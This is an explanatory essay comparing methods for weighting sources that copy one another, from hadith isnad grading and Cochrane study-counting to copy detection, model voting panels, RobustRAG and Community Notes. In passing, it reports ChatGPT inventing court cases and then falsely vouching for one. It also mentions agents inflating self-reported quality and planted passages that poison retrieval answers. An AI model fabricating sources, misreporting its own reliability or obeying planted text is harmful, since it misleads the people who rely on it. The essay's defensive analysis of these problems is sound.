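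A wrong page number makes a real paper harder to find, but an invented paper adds a nonexistent study to the apparent evidence. The invented reference often has a plausible title and names a respected journal, so it gains the journal's authority, as a miscited paper would.

In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had said yes, but this was not an independent check because ChatGPT was also the source of the case.

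Opposing lawyers and judges look up the cases cited in a brief, so they have a good chance of finding an invented one. Readers of a scientific review seldom check its references. Simkin and Roychowdhury had to estimate how many of the people who cited a real paper had read it, but nobody can have read an invented one. The same invented reference can appear in two articles without either writer having copied the other, because both may have used the same model, which can make the same mistake twice.

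Copying could also feed invented references back to chatbots. If an author prints a reference that one chatbot made up, another may later find it in a genuine article and treat the article as confirmation. The bixonimania paper shows that one step of this can happen, since a journal published it even though it cited a disease that did not exist.

Looking for the source is still the best check, but a missing page does not prove that a model invented the source. Seo and colleagues found that between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations, depending on the model, led to inaccessible pages. One was the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, a real report whose website had shut down months earlier.

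## Comparing ways to weight sources

Few readers can trace every report to its original evidence, so anyone who combines many reports needs a rule for how much each source counts. PageRank and TrustRank are two such rules based on links, and TrustRank spreads trust from hand-checked pages. Other rules do not use links. Some of these require a record of who told whom, some require a record of how often each source has been right, and a few are meant for people who have neither.

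### Grading every link in a chain

Hadith are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. After his death in 632, people passed them on through longer and longer chains of narrators, some of whom misremembered reports or made them up. Muslim scholars came to expect each report to carry an isnad, a list of the people who had passed it on. They kept biographical records of the narrators and graded them for honesty and accuracy.

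In hadith scholarship, a chain of narrators gets the grade of its weakest narrator, and a chain with a missing name counts as weak however good the others are. A second chain that shares no narrators with the first can raise the grade. Scholars judge the content separately, because a text with a flawless chain may still contradict something better established.

The weakest-link rule does not account for the length of the chain. Twenty narrators who are each reliable nine times in ten get the same grade as one such narrator, although by Laplace's calculation a report has only a 12% chance of passing through all twenty intact. The method also needs a good record of every narrator, and these records took generations of scholars to compile.

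Chains of transmission that look separate may share a narrator. If a hundred chains all run through one man who is wrong a fifth of the time, their agreement cannot bring the chance of error below a fifth. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) explains that hadith scholars called such a person a *madar*, or pivot, and considered chains less independent if they met. They also classified a report by the smallest number of narrators at any stage. If ten people heard it from two, who had heard it from another ten, it counted as a report with two narrators.

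In the mid-twentieth century the historian Joseph Schacht noticed that the chains of transmission for a given hadith nearly always meet at one person, and that a single chain runs from that person back to the Prophet or one of his companions. He called this person the common link and took the pattern as strong evidence that the report originated in that person's lifetime, according to *The Common Link and its Relation to Hadith Terminology* (2020). *The common link theory in hadith* describes the theory that grew out of his work, in which the common link invented both the text and the earlier names in the chain. Harald Motzki argued instead that the common link was often the first person to collect reports systematically and teach them to many students. A forger and a popular teacher would leave the same pattern of chains, so historians also have to compare the wording of the different versions.

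Schacht also thought that the more perfect a chain looked, the later someone had made it. Scholars who rejected reports with poor chains had given forgers a reason to supply good ones. Any system that rewards provenance has this problem if people can write their own provenance records.

Raja applied the method to AI systems that build a store of facts by passing documents through several programs, such as one that copies text from a file and one that summarizes it. Each program counts as a narrator and has a separate grade for each subject. The system gives a claim the grade of its weakest step, checks whether it contradicts the store, and then shows it to users, sends it to a human reviewer or quarantines it.

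To test this, Raja took 20,000 claims from physics textbooks and corrupted some of them, for example by changing digits or flipping signs. Four programs had known fault rates, and the system had to work out their grades from a sample of 30% of the claims.

| Program's fault rate | Grade the system gave it |
|---|---|
| 1% | Reliable |
| 2% | Acceptable |
| 15% | Rejected (in 49 of 50 cases) |
| 18% | None |

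The system quarantined all 4,057 claims that had passed through a rejected program. Most of them were probably sound, since a program that damages 15% of its material leaves the rest intact. The worst program was not rejected because it had handled too few of the sampled claims in any one subject to be graded. Grading each subject separately is more accurate, but it leaves less evidence for each grade.

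No corrupted claim reached users, but the system approved at most 4.8% of all claims, however many the reviewer had time to check. This was because the part that assessed content could not judge most textbook prose. Loosening the rule for downgrading programs raised the share to about 10%, but at the loosest settings the system graded none of the four programs correctly. A simpler system approved 20% of claims, but 15% of those contained errors. Raja concedes that the two systems cannot be compared when they approve such different shares of claims.

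Raja's system treats two chains as independent if they share no program, model family or original source. In one test it treated English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia as independent, and raised a claim's grade in all 603 matches it examined. Editors often write Simple English articles by simplifying the English ones, so many of these matches were probably reworded copies. Raja says this tested the machinery, not independence, and reports a better test using two physics textbooks by different authors. But both authors could still have repeated the same old mistake.

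### Counting studies instead of reports

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, has a simpler rule that reviewers must gather all the reports of a trial and count the trial once. In *Collecting data*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) call it wrong to treat "multiple reports of the same study as if they are multiple studies". Reviewers keep the secondary reports, which may describe the trial's design in more detail. In this respect the rule is better than showing a model one report per copy group, which discards the others.

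The reviewers have to know which reports describe the same trial. Two reports of one trial may share no authors, not mention each other and even give different results. A shared registration number shows that they belong together, but many older trials don't have one. When there is no number, Li and colleagues recommend comparing authors, sponsors, hospitals, doses, dates and numbers of patients, and writing to the researchers if still unsure.

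Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, measured what happens when reviewers don't notice that several papers report the same data. They collected the published trials of ondansetron, a drug against nausea and vomiting, and found that 17% of the full reports duplicated others and 28% of the patient data appeared more than once. Some researchers had disguised the repetition by changing the list of authors or the language.

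They then combined the trials' results statistically in a meta-analysis. They measured how many patients must take the drug for one to benefit, so a lower number means a more effective drug.

| Reports included | Patients treated for one to benefit |
|---|---|
| 19, each trial counted once | 6.4 |
| 25, including duplicates | 4.9 |

Tramèr and colleagues call this a 23% overestimate, based on the fall from 6.4 to 4.9. Measured as benefit per patient, the overestimate is about 31%, because 1/4.9 is that much larger than 1/6.4.

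Exact copies of an average trial would have made the estimate look more certain without changing it much. The estimate changed because researchers were more likely to republish trials in which the drug had done well. Newspapers may similarly favor the most alarming stories when they reprint, which would make the copies a biased sample as well as a redundant one.

The problem seems to be less common in some later work. *Duplicate publication of articles used in meta-analysis in Korea* reports duplicates in 6.9% of meta-analyses by Korean authors, but only six cases among 1,194 articles. The duplicates raised the average effect from 2.01 to 2.14 in one of the two meta-analyses that the researchers could recalculate, and did not change it in the other.

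Counting studies instead of reports corrects for repetition, but two fraudulent trials still count as two studies. The rule is also hard to use outside medicine because most observations there have no registration number. If the laboratory gave every water sample a number and reporters printed it, readers of the five newspapers could see that all five stories came from one test.

### Finding copiers by their mistakes

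When nobody has recorded who copied whom, shared mistakes may show it. Simkin and Roychowdhury inferred copying from repeated misprints, and the wrong weekday in the Niger reports pointed to a common source. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this idea into a method for combining databases that disagree.

The reasoning is that a question usually has one true answer and many false ones. Two careful sources will often agree because both are right, but they will seldom choose the same false answer by chance.

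Suppose two newspapers each print ten figures about the reservoir. A newspaper that does its own reporting gets 80% of its figures right, and its errors are spread evenly over ten possible wrong values. A copying newspaper takes 80% of its figures from the other and reports the rest itself. A simplified version of the 2009 model gives the following chances for any one figure.

| Result for one figure | Separate reporting | Copying | Ratio |
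|---|---|---|---|
| Same true value | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Same false value | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |
| Different values | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

Two newspapers working independently print the same false value for a figure with probability 0.2 × 0.2/10, or 0.004. If one copies from the other, the probability is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, that the original is wrong and the copier takes its figure, plus a small chance that the two match by coincidence. The overall ratio of the probability with copying to the probability without it is the product of the ratios for the ten figures.

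Suppose a reader, before comparing the figures in two newspapers, thinks there is a 10% chance that one copies the other. If the newspapers agree on ten true figures, the probability rises to 41%. If they agree on eight true figures and the same two false ones, it rises to 99.9%. If they agree on eight and differ on two, it drops to 2%.

The method then reduces the copier's vote. If a newspaper almost certainly copies 80% of its figures from another source, it gets about a fifth of a vote on any figure the two share, because there is about a one-in-five chance that it found the figure itself.

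Using shared errors requires knowing which values are errors, which is what the program is meant to determine. Dong and her colleagues therefore start with a vote, use the winning values to estimate each source's accuracy and the probability of copying, and repeat the vote with the new weights. The program continues estimating and voting until the results settle.

A method that detects copying from shared errors can be misled if its first vote picks the wrong values. If five newspapers regularly reprint an agency's wrong figures and two others regularly print the right ones, the wrong figures will win the first vote. The two accurate newspapers will then appear to share errors, so they will look like copiers.

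The method also needs a long record of shared questions, so it is of little use for new sites or for claims that nobody can compare with others. But it ignores wording and therefore catches rewritten articles better than a program that compares text. It can also catch sources that collude repeatedly, because from outside they look just like copiers.

### Scoring sources by checkable facts

*Knowledge-Based Trust*, published in 2015 by Dong and other researchers at Google, proposed rating websites by the accuracy of what they state instead of by their links. Programs extracted simple facts from pages, such as the year a reservoir opened, and recorded each as a subject, a property and a value. The method estimated which facts were true by comparing sites with one another and with a database, then scored each site by how many of its facts were right.

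The programs that read the pages also made mistakes. If a page gave the right year and a program misread it, the mistake would be counted against the page. The researchers therefore estimated the errors on the pages and the errors in reading them together. Several programs read the same pages, so an odd fact that only one of them found was more likely to be a misreading.

They applied this to 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored 119 million pages. Of the 15 gossip sites they looked at, 14 were in the top 15% of sites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy. PageRank and the accuracy scores measured different things, as Goldman's distinction between reputation and expertise would suggest.

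Google presented the work as research and did not announce that its search engine used it. The work remains the clearest attempt to measure reliability across the web without using authority as a substitute for it.

Its weakness is that the facts a program can check are seldom the ones readers worry about. A site could copy a thousand correct dates and populations from an encyclopedia, add one false story about the reservoir, and score 99.9%. That score would be an accurate average but wouldn't help a reader judge the story. Copying also distorts the estimate of what is true, since a false value on a thousand sites looks well supported. Raja adds that such methods grade the source but ignore the steps between the source and the reader, so they would not detect a summary that changed the figure.

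### Combining cautiously when dependence is unknown

An engineer may have two estimates with no idea whether one influenced the other. In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published covariance intersection, a rule for networks of sensors in which a reading may travel round the network and come back looking new. Given two estimates with stated variances V₁ and V₂, the combined variance V comes from

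1/V = ω/V₁ + (1 − ω)/V₂

The user chooses ω between 0 and 1, usually to minimize V. If the errors were independent, both estimates would get full weight and 1/V would be 1/V₁ + 1/V₂. Here the weights add up to one, so combining a reading with a copy of itself leaves the variance unchanged. If neither stated variance is too small, the combined one isn't either, whatever the correlation between the errors.

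Shao and colleagues describe rules of this kind as trading information for consistency. For a single quantity, the rule gives up a lot of information, because the best ω puts all the weight on the more precise source. The rule is more useful when each source is more precise about a different quantity. Suppose one laboratory measures lead with a variance of 1 and copper with a variance of 9, and another does the reverse. With ω at one half, the combined estimate for each metal has a variance of 1.8, compared with 0.9 if the laboratories were known to be independent. A reader who relied on only one laboratory would have a variance of 9 for one of the metals.

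For yes-or-no claims, a similar rule averages the sources' log-odds, the logarithms of the odds each source gives. If five newspapers are each right 65% of the time and all report that the lead is too high, the average corresponds to a probability of 0.65. That is right if all five reprinted one story, but far too low if they reported five separate tests, for which the probability should be about 0.96.

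Averaging still gives copies some influence when sources disagree. If five newspapers reprint the agency's claim and two deny it after separate tests, an equal average gives 0.57, compared with 0.865 from counting every newspaper and 0.35 from counting evidence roots. The average is much less wrong than the newspaper count, but still too high.

Weighting sources by their stated uncertainty fails when a source understates it, because that source gets most of the weight. Raja cites a 2026 result by Prakash on AI systems that hand tasks to the agents with the best self-reported quality. When agents could inflate those reports, this method could do worse than choosing agents at random.

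### Telling a model to count each source once

Metales and colleagues removed extra copies before giving the reports to a language model. An easier approach is to leave every report in the prompt and tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this in the autumn of 2026, using the cases in which two sources each give three reports of 65% reliability. Their instruction was to use the earliest report from each source, treat it as right 65% of the time, and ignore the rest.

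Because the cases have exact answers, the researchers could calculate how much accuracy a model would lose by following the instruction perfectly. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) in percentage points of probability. "Independent" means a source's three reports had unrelated errors, and "identical" means they always agreed.

| Model | Independent, no instruction | Independent, with instruction | Identical, no instruction | Identical, with instruction |
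|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Under 1 | 21 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Under 1 | 21 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12 | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 25 | No clear change | No clear change |

The instruction is correct when a source's reports are identical. Haiku had been counting such reports almost as separate evidence, and it improved a great deal with the instruction. When the reports have independent errors, the instruction discards two good reports out of three, and Opus and Sol followed it closely and were off by 21 points. For Haiku, the instruction went from harmful to helpful at a correlation somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6.

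Unlike the others, Luna had been underusing the reports rather than overcounting them. It also mostly ignored the instruction. In the 415 cases with independent errors where following the instruction would have meant moving away from the starting probability, it gave the required answer once. Its answers still moved slightly in the right direction, so checking whether a model follows the instruction is a poor way to find out whether the instruction helps.

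The rule works better if a reader counts the majority view once when a source's three reports split two to one, instead of counting whichever report came first. This reduces the typical loss from 21 points to 14 when errors are independent, and from 15 to 7 when their correlation is 0.3.

Shao and colleagues also tried a milder note, which told models that copies add nothing but that different reports from one source may add something. It did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it helped little where the strict instruction helped most. Haiku's typical error on identical reports fell only from 18 points to 17. They advise running a model with and without an instruction on questions with known answers, and keeping the instruction if the answers improve. This is affordable, since all the tests on one model cost between $0.43 and $80.

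Telling a model to count each source once works only if someone has labelled which reports share a source. If a link farm runs a thousand sites under a thousand names, the model will count a thousand sources.

### Asking several models

People who distrust one model's judgment often ask several and take a vote. The argument for this goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right.

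Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula for dependent sources the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

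The vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model scored 71.8%. Independent voters of the same quality would have reached about 94%. On two further sets of questions, the vote scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below the best model, although a user would need the correct answers to know which model was best.

All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, unanimous answers would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Someone who treats a unanimous answer as near-certain therefore underestimates the risk of error by a factor of several hundred.

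Choosing models from different companies did not help much. The two models whose errors matched most closely came from Anthropic and Google. Telling the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, including weighting each model by its measured accuracy. The best stable method closed 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

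Part of the correlation may come from ambiguous questions. On many of the sentence pairs, a model that disagrees with most people may have a defensible reading that other models share. But ambiguity does not explain all of the correlation, because on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only about 2.7 independent ones. People share errors too, and Kohli estimates that ten human judges were worth between 4 and 6 independent ones.

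The panel included several models that are now well behind the best, so the figure for current models may differ. Newer models could still make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same text. And if nine models read the same five reprints about the reservoir, their answers still rest on one laboratory test, however many of them agree.

### Answering from each source separately

When a model reads all its documents at once, one planted page can change the whole answer, as it did in Guo's experiments. RobustRAG, a defence proposed by Xiang and others in 2024, has the model answer the question from each retrieved passage separately, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer based on it. A program then combines the answers. In one version, it collects the important words in them, drops those that appear too rarely, and has the model write a final answer from the rest.

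The advantage is a guarantee that a limited number of planted passages can't remove the right answer, whatever they contain. In a simplified example, a search returns ten passages, six of which lead to the right answer, and a word is kept only if it appears in the answers from at least three passages. An attacker who controls two passages can put a false word into only two answers, which is too few. Even if those two passages replace good ones, four good passages remain, which is enough to keep the right answer.

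The guarantee requires a limit on how many passages the attacker controls. Even without an attack, an agency's mistake reprinted in five passages would appear in five separate answers and easily pass the filter. If only one passage held the correct figure, its answer would be dropped as too rare. Reading each passage separately also fails on questions that need two documents together, such as whether the lead level in one report exceeds the legal limit given in another.

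Guo's removal check has the opposite problem with reprints, because it gives each one almost no weight. Grouping copies first would help both methods.

A 2025 successor, ReliabilityRAG, looks for the largest set of documents that do not contradict one another and prefers documents that the search engine ranked higher. That preference makes sense if a high rank is a sign of reliability, but it also gives a spammer who can raise a page's rank more influence over the answer, so the problems of ranking by links return.

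### Agreement between people who usually disagree

If errors come partly from people's loyalties, agreement between opponents is better evidence than agreement between friends. Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) began testing in 2021 as Birdwatch, relies on this principle. Users write notes that correct or add context to posts, other users rate them, and the site displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

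The program predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the user is, and iₙ is how helpful the note seems to everybody. The last term, for viewpoint, is positive if the user and the note lean the same way and negative if they lean in opposite ways. The program infers these leanings from past ratings. A note needs a high iₙ to appear, and the program penalizes a large iₙ more heavily than a large viewpoint term, so it attributes support to shared viewpoint where it can.

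Suppose 900 users lean one way and 100 lean the other.

| Note | Helpful to the 900 | Helpful to the 100 | Share of all ratings | Score with viewpoint removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.50 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.70 |

A simple vote would choose note A. If we ignore the penalty and differences in generosity, the formula splits A's ratings into 0.5 plus or minus 0.4 for viewpoint, and ranks B higher. Adding another 10,000 users to the larger side would not change this, so a side can't win by recruiting more users.

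A cheater has to control accounts that seem to belong to both camps, and giving each one a convincing history of ratings takes time. Failures without cheating are probably more common. A correct note on a divisive subject may never get enough support from one side. Both sides may also share a mistake, as people of all politics have about spinach.

The rule measures whether sources are free of a shared political bias, but not whether they got their information independently. If a left-wing newspaper and a right-wing one both print the news agency's story about the reservoir, their agreement shows that neither thought the story too slanted to run, but both reports rest on the same test of the water.

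### The designs compared

The table rates how well each method handles six problems. A link farm here is a group of many linked sites, run by one operator, that all make the same claim. A corrupted trusted source used to be reliable but has begun to mislead, whether through a bribe, a break-in or a new owner. A lone correct source is right when most others are wrong.

"Good" means that the method usually handles the problem, "Mixed" that it does so only under conditions such as a long record or accurate labels, and "Poor" that it usually fails. Nobody has tested every method on every problem, so most ratings are inferred from how the methods work. The rating for isnad grading assumes that the recorded chains are genuine, and the rating for several models assumes that the models all read the same documents.

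No method is rated "Good" against collusion because two colluding sources look like two honest ones that agree, unless they collude often enough to leave a pattern. The ratings for a lone correct source are mostly low because methods that resist a single liar usually do so by requiring agreement, which also excludes a single truthful source.

| Method | Link farm | Verbatim copies | Reworded copies | Collusion | Corrupted trusted source | Lone correct source |
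|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRank | Good | Poor | Poor | Mixed | Poor | Poor |
| One report per copy group | Mixed | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor | Mixed |
| Isnad grading | Good | Good | Good | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Counting studies | Good | Good | Mixed | Poor | Mixed | Mixed |
| Finding copiers by shared errors | Mixed | Good | Good | Mixed | Poor | Mixed |
| Knowledge-Based Trust | Mixed | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Mixed |
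| Cautious averaging | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Poor | Mixed |
| Instruction to count sources once | Poor | Mixed | Mixed | Poor | Poor | Mixed |
| Asking several models | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Answering from each source separately | Mixed | Poor | Poor | Mixed | Good | Poor |
| Agreement across opposed groups | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Poor | Mixed |
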